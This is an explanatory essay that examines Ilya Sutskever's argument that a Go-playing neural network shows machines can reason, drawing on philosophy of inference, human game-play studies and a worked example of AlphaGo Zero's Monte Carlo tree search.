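# Is reasoning a kind of search? What Go-playing AI shows about machine reasoning, and what it does not

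## The argument from Go and the background it needs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that neural networks can reason. He and the host recorded the episode, *Ilya Sutskever*, before the pandemic, and it was released on 8 May 2020. His evidence was a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure finds values for these numbers from examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand.

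Fridman asked whether neural networks could reason, and Sutskever replied, "Why not?" He pointed to AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. Such programs normally choose their moves with the help of explicit search, in which a program outside the network generates, evaluates and compares possible continuations. Sutskever said that even without this search, the network plays Go "better than 99.9% of all humans", and he asked if that wasn't "an existence proof that neural networks can reason".

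Fridman then brought in search as a model of reasoning. He said reasoning is "akin to search", a "stepwise consideration of possibilities" in which each step builds on earlier ones until some insight arrives. He granted that a single network playing Go without search does something "kind of like that", so he accepted the existence proof, but only for "a particular constrained environment". He asked about a more general kind of reasoning, "off the board". Sutskever answered that there is one other existence proof, and confirmed Fridman's guess that it was humans.

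Written out, the exchange contains these claims:

1. Playing Go well requires reasoning. (Sutskever)
2. A neural network alone, without search, plays Go well. (Sutskever)
3. So neural networks can reason. (Sutskever's conclusion)
4. Reasoning is the sequential consideration of possibilities. (Fridman)

Premise 1 is supported more by agreement than by argument. Sutskever said that "we all agree" on it, and Fridman replied that he thought he agreed but did not find the matter trivial. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about a particular kind of machine. Judging either premise requires knowing a little about Go and about what the network does when it picks a move.

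### Go and its game tree

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who occupies every empty point next to an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who holds more of the board wins, after White receives a few points for moving second.

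Go has no dice and no hidden cards, so in principle a player could find the best move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. The game tree contains all of these continuations. Its root is the present position, each legal move is a branch, and each branch splits again with the opponent's replies. With about $b$ legal moves per position and games of about $d$ moves, the tree contains roughly $b^d$ sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first AlphaGo paper, which Sutskever co-authored, puts $b$ at about 250 and $d$ at about 150 for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. That comes to about $10^{360}$ sequences for Go and $10^{123}$ for chess, too many to search in full in either game.

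A player with good judgement can search less of the tree by trying only the promising moves instead of all 250, and by judging who is winning without playing each line out to its end. AlphaGo gets both kinds of judgement from neural networks. Its policy network gives each possible move a probability of being good, and its value network estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo's explicit search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses both networks to build a small part of the tree.

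The case for premise 1 is easiest to see in a ladder. One player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone on the far side may decide whether the chase ends in capture. People learn early to work out the result by following the moves in their heads. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in its training, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes as surprising.

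### What the network does when it picks a move

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies some simple operation to the results and hands the new list to the next layer. A typical layer computes

$$h_{k+1} = \max(0,\; W_k h_k + b_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the list that comes in, and the weights $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the adjustable numbers. The $\max$ replaces negative results with zero. Without some such bend in the function, a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

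AlphaGo Zero combines policy and value in one network. The input is a stack of seventeen 19×19 grids. Eight show the player's own stones at the current step and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's stones at the same steps, and one shows whose turn it is. The network outputs 362 move probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, and a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates the outcome. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, it takes 81 layers to get from the board to the move probabilities, however easy or hard the position is.

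To play without search, the program runs one forward pass and takes the move with the highest probability. It does not try out moves on a simulated board first. This is what "just the neural network" means in premise 2.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a position, measures how far the output is from a target, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times. For the first AlphaGo, the initial targets were human experts' moves in 30 million positions, and the network learned to predict the expert's move 57% of the time. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its targets were the winners of games it played against itself and the moves its search chose in those games. So "without search" in premise 2 refers only to how the network chooses moves during play, because search had a large part in training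 it.

"Plays well" also needs a measure, and the AlphaGo papers use Elo, a rating scale from chess. The difference between two players' ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ predicts A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) explains that the constant 400 sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the pool of players whose games produced them. A figure like "99.9% of all humans" therefore needs some further link between the programs' ratings and human ones. Sutskever gave no source for his figure. The 2017 paper reports a rating of 3,055 for a network playing without search, but that network was AlphaGo Zero's, and Sutskever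 named its successor, AlphaZero.

### Does good play need reasoning, and does reasoning need search?

If premise 2 is true, whether the conclusion follows depends on the word "requires" in premise 1. For Sutskever's argument to be valid, premise 1 has to mean that *nothing* could play Go well without reasoning. Strong human players certainly reason when they play, but that doesn't show that anything that plays as well must reason too. A person has to work through steps to multiply two large numbers, for example, while a printed table gives the same product without any.

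A giant table of memorised positions cannot plausibly explain AlphaGo Zero's play. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which makes about $10^{172}$ arrangements (not all of them legal). The larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games of at most 722 moves each, or at most about 21 billion positions. Nearly every middle-game position it meets is therefore new, and the network has to generalise. But a system can generalise without reasoning. People can recognise a face from a new angle, and few would call this reasoning.

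The best reason for caution comes from Sutskever himself, who told Fridman that a network trained on a task that doesn't require reasoning is "not going to reason", because it will solve the problem "in the easiest way possible". His argument therefore works only if Go has no shortcut that bypasses reasoning. If there is one, training will tend to find it, and strong play will not be evidence of reasoning.

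Premise 4 makes the matter sharper. Its word "sequential" is cheap to satisfy, since every forward pass is sequential in the sense that layer 40 works on what layer 39 produced. The demanding part is "consideration of possibilities". Read strictly, this means that something in the process stands for moves not yet made, and that the choice depends on it. Now take four claims:

- Playing Go well requires reasoning.
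- The network alone plays Go well.
- Reasoning is the sequential consideration of possibilities.
- Nothing of that kind happens inside a forward pass.

They cannot all be true. Anyone who accepts the first three must predict that the network contains internal look-ahead, meaning that it represents future moves and uses them within a single pass, with no outside program. Researchers can test that prediction by examining the network's internal activity. If they found no look-ahead, anyone who kept premise 4 would have to concede that Go can be played well without reasoning. The alternative is to drop premise 4 and count good play as reasoning whatever produces it. Sutskever's conclusion then follows immediately, but reasoning need not be search, and we can no longer use Fridman's comparison to say what reasoning is.

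Playing strength alone can't decide between these positions, because an Elo rating records only results. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which capture reliable relations between inputs and outputs, and explanatory models, which also identify the parts and activities that produce them. "This network turns positions into strong moves" is a phenomenal description. Brain science has faced the same difficulty. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain, and treats its classical version as "a cautionary tale" about guessing at inner structure from behaviour and theory alone.

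### What an existence proof can establish

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, and the simplest way to give one is to produce an example. For instance, 2 is an even prime, so even primes exist. One example is also enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and Sutskever had such claims in mind. Earlier in the interview he recalled that people in machine learning "simply didn't think that neural networks could do much", and that hard, undeniable results had ended the argument. A network that reasons about even one game disproves the claim that no neural network can reason.

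The number 2 proves that an even prime exists, but the proof doesn't show that there are others, and in fact there are none. Similarly, "some network reasons in some domain" is a much weaker claim than "some network reasons in every domain where people do", and no amount of strength at Go establishes the second. Nor does strength establish reliability, since a player can beat 99.9% of opponents over many games and still misjudge a certain type of position every time it comes up.

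Sutskever's second existence proof, humans, does cover general reasoning, since people can reason about nearly anything. But it works only if the brain is a neural network in the sense that matters, which Sutskever assumed. He compared a ten-layer network to a tenth of a second of brain activity, in which a neuron has time to fire about ten times and a person can recognise an object. The analogy is loose, but at that rate AlphaGo Zero's 81 layers correspond to about eight tenths of a second. People take minutes or days to prove theorems, and their brain activity feeds back into itself the whole time. So if the analogy holds, the human case shows that a network can reason when it runs for a long time and builds on its own earlier states, but not that one pass through a fixed stack of layers is enough. Sutskever allowed for this when he said that the networks that produce future breakthroughs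 in reasoning might be a little deeper and "a little bit more recurrent", meaning that they feed more of their own state back in.

Most current evidence about machine reasoning outside board games comes from language models, including the evidence on Sutskever's proposed test of proving an unproven theorem. A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability to every possible next token. A simple program then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes, and each pass can draw on everything written so far. In written-out reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, so later passes can use them. A reasoning model is a language model that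 developers have trained to do this at length through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a good result.

Sutskever's example combines two conditions that can occur separately. When AlphaZero's network picks a Go move unaided, it uses no search program and only a single forward pass. A reasoning model that writes for ten minutes may also have no search program, but it has made thousands of passes, and its text may well go through one possibility after another.

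## What reasoning is, what search is, and whether one is a form of the other

To test Fridman's comparison of reasoning with search, we need definitions of both words that don't settle the question in advance. Search is easier to define because programmers have had to specify it for machines.

### What a search consists of

A search has these parts:

- *States*: the situations that can arise. In Go, these are board positions.
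- *Operators*: the steps that turn one state into another. In Go, these are the legal moves.
- *A goal test or an evaluation*: a goal test recognises a finished solution, while an evaluation gives any state a score.
- *An order of exploration*: the rule for choosing which state to work on next. A program may follow each line to its end before it starts another, or return after every step to the line that looks best so far.

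In a two-player game the opponent picks every second move, so the scores need a further rule. Suppose a program has scored the positions at the ends of the lines it followed. It then works backwards. If $T(s,a)$ is the position that results from playing move $a$ in position $s$, the value of $s$ to the program is

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a\, v(T(s,a)) & \text{when the program is to move} \\ \min_a\, v(T(s,a)) & \text{when the opponent is to move.} \end{cases}$$

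A move is therefore only as good as the position after the opponent's best reply. Chess players apply the same rule when they decline to take a pawn because doing so would lose them a knight.

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, claimed that all intelligent problem solving works by search. Their *heuristic search hypothesis* holds that a system solves a problem by generating symbolic expressions and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers the search towards promising candidates. They presented the hypothesis as a generalisation from twenty years of work with programs and human subjects, and said they had no proof.

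Newell and Simon's main argument is that recognising a solution is easier than producing one. A beginner can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that leads straight to it from the opening position. A thinker with limited time must therefore generate candidates and test them. Newell and Simon thought a system that knows enough about a problem goes directly to the answer and searches only when it lacks that knowledge, so they came close to treating more search as a sign of less intelligence.

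Newell and Simon stretched the word "search" to cover solving an equation such as $5x + 3 = 2x + 9$. Subtracting $2x$ from both sides, then subtracting 3, then dividing by 3 gives $x = 2$. Each step modifies the previous expression to bring it closer to the required form, and no step has to be undone. They described this as a search tree with one branch at every node.

Fridman's phrase "consideration of possibilities" hardly fits a process that only ever produces one possibility, so it helps to distinguish two senses of search. *Broad search* is any stepwise modification of states towards a goal, including the algebra. *Narrow search* also requires the process to generate at least two alternatives, evaluate them, and choose between them based on those evaluations.

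### Reasoning as inference

Philosophers who write about reasoning tend to start with examples simpler than a game of chess. You remember that it rained last night, you know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and you conclude that the streets are wet. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what distinguishes an inference like this from thoughts that merely follow or cause one another. A depressed man's thought that he is having fun may regularly cause him to think that the world is full of suffering, but he has not inferred the second thought from the first.

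Boghossian answers with what he calls the Taking Condition, which says that a person infers something only if they regard the premises as support for it and come to believe it because of that support. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but the condition explains why a person who claimed to infer it from them in one step, without knowing any proof, would not be making even a risky inference. They couldn't see the axioms as supporting the theorem. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious than the rest of us do.

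This account fits the argument from Go awkwardly. Boghossian limits it to conscious and voluntary reasoning, which would rule out a neural network however it plays. He also sets aside practical reasoning, which ends in a decision to act, and choosing a Go move is practical reasoning. Wright (2012), who would drop the Taking Condition, points out that people can infer from a supposition, or even from something they believe to be false. This suits games better, since a Go player who thinks "if I cut here, White must extend, and then I lose the corner" is inferring from a supposition.

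Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, defines reasoning in a way that covers decisions too. On this account, reasoning is following a rule. You follow a rule when you are disposed to act in a certain way and to have it *seem right* to you relative to the rule. Seeming right involves being open to correction, but it needn't involve any special feeling. If you answer "54" when someone asks for nine sixes, you accept that a check, such as taking 6 from 60, could change your mind, but if someone asks you to pick a number at random and you say 125, there is nothing to check. Someone who follows a rule badly is still reasoning, provided the mistake seems right to them.

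Broome's condition separates Go programs that search explicitly from networks that run a single forward pass. A single pass gives the network no chance to revise its choice, and repeating the pass on the same input gives the same output. A program with explicit search has at least a crude counterpart of checking, since the move that looked best after a thousand positions may no longer look best after ten thousand. This does not settle whether anything seems right *to* the program.

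*Inferential transitions* argues that inference is, at its core, a transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the thinker's architecture. The thinker needn't have any belief about the rules. This account is much less demanding than Boghossian's, so a machine could satisfy it more easily, although a Go network would still need sentence-like inner representations.

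None of these accounts mentions alternatives. In all of them, whether a process is reasoning depends on how one thought leads to the next, not on how many other thoughts were in competition.

### Three standards for saying that a system reasons

Search and inference are both processes. People often judge whether something reasons without looking at its processes at all, so it pays to say which standard is in use:

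- *Results*: a system reasons if it reliably solves problems that people solve by reasoning.
- *Process*: a system reasons if the right kind of thing goes on inside it, such as inference or narrow search.
- *New cases*: a system reasons if it continues to succeed on problems unlike those that it, or its makers, prepared for.

Premise 1, that playing Go well requires reasoning, has to connect a claim about results with a claim about process. The first is that a network alone plays Go well, and the second is that reasoning is the sequential consideration of possibilities. If "reasoning" in premise 1 just means success at tasks like Go, the premise is true by definition, and Sutskever's conclusion adds nothing to the claim that the network plays well. The conclusion is interesting if "reasoning" means a kind of process, but then premise 1 needs evidence.

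Fridman applies the new-cases standard when he asks about reasoning "off the board." That standard can be met to different degrees, because a new case could be a position the network hasn't processed before, a familiar game with one rule changed, an entirely new game, or a problem that isn't a game. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

### Five hard cases

The rain deduction meets the results standard, and most people would readily call it reasoning. It contains no narrow search, because the thinker never considers that the streets might be dry. It is even a hard case for the Taking Condition. Boghossian later granted that in this quick inference the conclusion comes "seemingly immediately and automatically", apparently without any separate state of taking the premises to support it.

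A brute-force chess program is the reverse case. It generates every legal move and every reply to a fixed depth, scores the final positions and works backwards with the minimax rule above. This is clearly narrow search, and it works even in positions that nobody has seen before. Yet many people hesitate to say that the program reasons, because it spends as much effort on absurd moves as on good ones. Newell and Simon would have called it a searcher with little intelligence. But the step from "every reply leaves me worse off" to "this move is bad" is a good inference, and the program makes it millions of times. Anyone who denies that the program reasons needs grounds other than its method, such as Broome's requirement that the steps seem right to someone.

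The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine to show that good results are not enough to make something intelligent. An hour of typing allows only a finite number of conversations. Suppose programmers list every one in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine would converse sensibly for an hour whatever anyone typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

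Block offers sceptics a comparison from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's move onto the other board, so his play looks brilliant even though he contributes nothing to it.

Block also describes a version of the machine that stores the conversations as a tree and follows one branch after another. He calls it a "tree-searcher", but it performs no narrow search, because it evaluates nothing when it replies. The new-cases standard also gives an odd result for this machine. It never fails on a new case within the hour, but only because its makers covered every case in advance, and it has no stored replies for anything after the hour.

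*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the lesson Block draws and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, disqualifies it. But Block's conclusion is modest. He needs only one kind of process that doesn't count as intelligent, and looking up stored answers is a good candidate. He doesn't require a thinker to work the way people do, and he counts as intelligent some imagined Martians who converse and trade with us but whose minds process information quite differently.

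By Block's argument, a Go network trained on the choices of a search program is not another Jones. Jones and the look-up machine repeat moves or lines that somebody else produced for that exact situation. In a new middle-game position, the network has no stored answer to repeat, so it produces its move itself. This doesn't settle whether the network is reasoning.

Suppose a chess master glances at a board and sees mate in two. If the master only recognised a familiar pattern, there was no narrow search. We can't tell from the move alone whether the master did this or calculated for ten seconds. Boghossian's remark about Ramanujan applies here, since an expert may reach in one step a conclusion that takes most people many. Broome's account also gives us a useful test, which is to ask the master "what if the king takes the rook?" The master will have an answer, and can use such questions to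 check the first judgement. If a system produced the same move but could do nothing more with the question, we would have less reason to credit it with an inference.

Finding a proof usually involves both search and inference. A mathematician tries induction and gets stuck, tries contradiction and gives that up too, then succeeds with a third approach. Choosing among approaches is narrow search. Each line within an approach is an inference, and so is each line of the published proof, which omits the failed attempts. A student who follows the published proof reasons at every line without exploring alternatives.

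### The case that reasoning is search, and two objections

The best case for Fridman's premise is that people reason when they don't already know what to do, so they have to choose among several things they might do or believe. According to *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, most cognitive theories assume that planning requires a tree search over an internal model of the task. Everyday inferences can also involve choosing among possibilities. Boghossian describes a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree. The boy thinks that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so his friend must be behind the hedge. In making this inference, the boy considers two hiding places and eliminates one.

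One objection is that some reasoning, such as the rain deduction, explores no alternatives. A defender can reply, as Newell and Simon did about their equation, that the deduction is a search whose tree has only one branch. A better reply is that the exploring happened elsewhere. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and we want to know whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. It is quicker to notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. This argument tries no arrangements, but Newell and Simon suggested that the search may have moved from possible coverings to possible ways of describing the problem. That is plausible for whoever first thought of the colours, but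 less plausible for someone who only follows the argument.

A worse problem for the one-branch answer is that almost any computation can be redescribed as broad search. In a forward pass, we can treat each layer's list of numbers as a state, each layer as an operator, and reaching the last layer as the goal. The network then counts as searching no matter what it computes, and so do Block's machine and a pocket calculator doing long division. If premise 4 meant only this, it would be true of every computer ever built, and we could confirm it without looking inside a Go network.

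The defender can reply by insisting on the narrow sense of search, which makes the claim testable. The process must represent at least two alternatives separately, score each one, and choose based on the scores. If an experimenter lowered one alternative's score, the choice should shift, as it would in a brute-force chess program. The calculator has no such scores to lower. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a brain or a neural network.

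But with this reply, premise 4 no longer works as a definition of reasoning. The rain deduction and the student's reading of a proof are reasoning without search in the narrow sense. Premise 4 therefore leaves out much reasoning, unless "search" is meant so broadly that the premise is almost uninformative. Search is better understood as one way of organising inferences, which a thinker needs when there are several possible next steps and they don't know enough to choose between them.

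So finding narrow search inside a network would be strong evidence that it reasons, on the process standard. If researchers found none, the network might still reason in some other way, but anyone claiming that it does would have to say how. Finding only a single future move represented in the network would be weaker evidence than finding narrow search, because it would show look-ahead but not a comparison of alternatives.

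A restricted version of Fridman's premise is still true. In a game, alternatives are part of the problem because the opponent can choose among replies, so anyone reasoning about whether a move works has to consider what the opponent might do. But a player can choose good moves without reasoning about them.

### Does Go require reasoning of every player, or only of people?

Premise 1, "playing Go well requires reasoning", has to be limited to players that could exist, because read literally it is false. A Go version of Block's machine, with a good move stored for every position, would play superbly without reasoning. Nobody could build such a table, because Go has far more legal positions than the observable universe has atoms. Any player that could exist must therefore handle positions it has no stored move for, and it could do this by search, by recognising patterns, or by some mixture.

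Humans are the only players that everyone agrees can reason, so how much of their strength comes from search? The best evidence is from chess and simpler games. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), first published in Dutch in 1946, reports how players chose moves while thinking aloud. De Groot asked the players, who included grandmasters and two world champions, to describe their plans, calculations and other considerations as fully as possible.

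*Chess players' thinking revisited* (Gobet, 1998) summarises the main result, which is that players at different levels did not differ in how deeply they searched or how many positions they examined. Grandmasters rarely looked at more than a hundred continuations. They stood out because they turned to the good moves much sooner. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

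Critics replied that de Groot's weaker players were themselves strong, which would hide any difference between experts and ordinary players. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeats the study with six grandmasters, five international masters, six players of expert rank and five from the class below. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the rest, and both groups searched much faster than the players in earlier studies. Even so, the study supports de Groot's overall conclusions, though with 22 players it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

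If masters don't search much more than weaker players, their advantage must come from what they see in a position. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to identify the groups of pieces that players see as units. Three players, from novice to master, copied a chess position that stayed in view, and also rebuilt positions from memory after seeing them for five seconds. Chase and Simon used the players' glances at the board in the copying task, and their long pauses in the memory task, to infer where one group ended and the next began. Experiments of this type made it widely known that masters remember real positions far better than weaker players do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. This suggests that masters have learned patterns of play and do not simply have better memories. By one early estimate, master-level play requires about 50,000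 such patterns.

For about thirty years, the evidence seemed to favour recognition. The strongest challenge comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It is simple to learn, but has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ possible unfinished positions. Because the game is simpler than chess, they could fit a detailed model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by counting patterns of pieces, searches from the most promising line, prunes weak branches, and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do.

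In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to, far better than chance. Versions without tree search did worse. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model visited in its search correlated with the squares the players looked at, by 0.54 on average. This is good evidence that people playing this game consider possible continuations.

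Thirty other people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth, the length of the best line in the model's tree, rose from session to session. Their Elo ratings rose by 90 points, enough for an expected score of about 0.63 against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while the quality of the players' quick evaluations fell slightly. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app, whose quick evaluations improved too.

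The planning gain alone would give an expected score of about 0.55, a real but small improvement. In another experiment, thirty people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned more deeply but played no better, according to the model because they also overlooked more. All the depth figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe a plan directly. The fitted depth of four to six moves is higher than players report, and it falls if the model stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change.

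*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, describes the game as relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go, where many important features take years to learn. They also found that better players were better at remembering the patterns on the board, and suggest that recognizing patterns helps players search deeper by letting them evaluate positions faster.

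All these players had some practice, but the new-cases standard calls for people who have none. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed 121 board games, nearly all new to their participants, by varying the board, the rules and the winning condition of games like tic-tac-toe. In one experiment, 302 people played each other at 40 of the new games and at tic-tac-toe itself, and no one played the same game twice. Collins and colleagues compared almost 10,000 of their moves with several models. The model that best matched the moves looks one move ahead, scores each option by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, and then picks with some randomness. It matched them better than random choice or a model that searches about five moves deep. It did less well at some unusual games, including those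 in which completing a row *loses*, and its advantage shrank towards the end of games.

People can also judge a game before they play it. Another 238 participants read the rules and estimated how likely the first player was to win. A model that simulated about six quick games, looking one step ahead at each move, reproduced their estimates almost as well as the noise in the data allowed ($R^2 = 0.81$, against a ceiling of about 0.82). Monte Carlo tree search, which examines far more positions, matched them less well ($R^2 = 0.60$).

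The best-fitting model of first-time play still generates alternatives, scores them and uses the scores to help choose a move, so it performs narrow search, though only one move deep. The games studied resemble ones most people know, and Collins and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to Go or chess. If it does, people need to consider some possibilities from their first game of Go, and most of the difference between a beginner and a master could still be judgement.

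## How AlphaGo and its successors combine search with learned judgement

For decades, Go programs could search but had very little judgement. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that around 2000 the world's strongest program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves. By then, programs had beaten the human champions at chess, checkers and Othello. Silver attributes the difference to the difficulty of evaluating Go positions as well as the size of the game. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. In Go, both players usually have about the same number of stones on the board, and the winner depends on which areas will become territory hundreds of moves later. Strong players can see this at a glance, but nobody knew how to program that judgement.

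### Why no program can search all of Go

Black can open on any of 361 points, White can reply on any of the remaining 360, and so on. After only five moves there are already about six trillion possible sequences. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who recently rebuilt AlphaGo on his own, puts the length of a game between programs at 250 to 300 moves. Games between people are shorter, because the players stop once they agree on who owns what, while the scoring rules that programs use require them to play every area out. A game of 300 moves allows about

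$$361 \times 360 \times \dots \times 62 \approx 10^{684}$$

sequences, if we ignore captures. Many of these reach the same position in a different order, and a program can merge them, but this still leaves far too many positions to search.

AlphaGo's two networks shrink this tree. The policy network reduces its breadth, so the program tries fewer moves in each position, and the value network reduces its depth, so the program can stop before the end of the game. With the more modest figures of 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, a program that tried only five moves in each position but followed every line to the end would face $5^{150}$, or about $10^{105}$, sequences. If it tried all 250 moves but stopped after ten turns, it would face about $10^{24}$. Doing both leaves about ten million, which a computer can handle. AlphaGo follows promising lines further than others and may never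 look at the worst moves, so its limits aren't fixed like the ones in this example.

Before AlphaGo, the best programs dealt with depth through *rollouts*. They played a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and used the average result as the position's value. Rémi Coulom combined rollouts with a search tree in 2006, and the method became known as Monte Carlo tree search, because "Monte Carlo" is a general name for estimation by random sampling. Silver says these programs reached the level of strong amateurs and then stalled. AlphaGo's value network instead estimates a position's value without playing it out. In the first AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues report that a single evaluation by the network came close to the accuracy of rollouts using their strongest policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

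### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS starts with a tree that contains only the current position, and then grows it a little at a time. Each round of growth is called a *simulation* and has four steps:

1. *Selection.* The program starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. *Expansion.* It adds branches for the legal moves from that position. The policy network gives each branch a probability, called its prior.
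3. *Evaluation.* The value network estimates who will win from the new position.
4. *Backup.* The program carries this estimate back along the path it took and updates the average value of every move on the way. The sign flips at each step, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

In AlphaGo Zero, a single forward pass supplies both the priors and the value. The score in the selection step is

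$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \times P(a) \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where

- $Q(a)$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move $a$, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win;
- $P(a)$ is the move's prior;
- $n(a)$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ from this position;
- $N$ is the total number of times it has tried any move from this position;
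- $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours exploration.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly or that the program has rarely tried. Each visit to a move raises $n$ and reduces that move's bonus, while visits to the other moves raise $N$ and slowly increase the bonus. A search that runs for long enough will therefore try even a move with a low prior.

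When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest $Q$, because that average might rest on a single mistaken evaluation. A move gets many visits only if its score stays high as the search continues.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without search, the program would play A. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that every simulation through A returns a value of −0.2, through B +0.1, and through C +0.5. In a real search these values would vary, because each simulation evaluates a different position further down the tree. Let $c = 2$, and let $Q = 0$ for untried moves.

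At the start $N = 0$, so all three scores are 0, and the first visit goes to the move with the highest prior, A. For the second simulation $N = 1$ and the scores are

- A: $-0.2 + 2 \times 0.6 \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.4$
- B: $0 + 2 \times 0.3 \times \frac{1}{1} = 0.6$
- C: $0 + 2 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1} = 0.2$

The program tries B. The table gives the scores before each of the sixteen simulations.

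| Simulation | $N$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 0.649 | 0.524 | 0.283 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 0.493 | 0.620 | 0.346 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 | A |
| 6 | 5 | 0.471 | 0.547 | 0.447 | B |
| 7 | 6 | 0.535 | 0.467 | 0.490 | A |
| 8 | 7 | 0.435 | 0.497 | 0.529 | C |
| 9 | 8 | 0.479 | 0.524 | 0.783 | C |
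| 10 | 9 | 0.520 | 0.550 | 0.700 | C |
| 11 | 10 | 0.559 | 0.574 | 0.658 | C |
| 12 | 11 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.633 | C |
| 13 | 12 | 0.631 | 0.620 | 0.615 | A |
| 14 | 13 | 0.521 | 0.641 | 0.620 | B |
| 15 | 14 | 0.548 | 0.549 | 0.625 | C |
| 16 | 15 | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.611 | C |

For seven simulations the program ignores C, but its bonus keeps growing. Before the eighth, A has had four visits and B three, and the scores are

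- A: $-0.2 + 2 \times 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{7}}{5} = 0.435$
- B: $0.1 + 2 \times 0.3 \times \frac{\sqrt{7}}{4} = 0.497$
- C: $0 + 2 \times 0.1 \times \frac{\sqrt{7}}{1} = 0.529$

The program now tries C for the first time and gets back +0.5. In the next comparison, C scores $0.5 + 2 \times 0.1 \times \frac{\sqrt{8}}{2} = 0.783$, well ahead of the others, and the program stays with C until it has visited it five times in a row. By the thirteenth simulation, C's bonus has shrunk so much that the program tries A and then B again, but neither result improves, and it returns to C. The final visit counts are A 5, B 4 and C 7, so the program plays C, the move that the policy network rated lowest.

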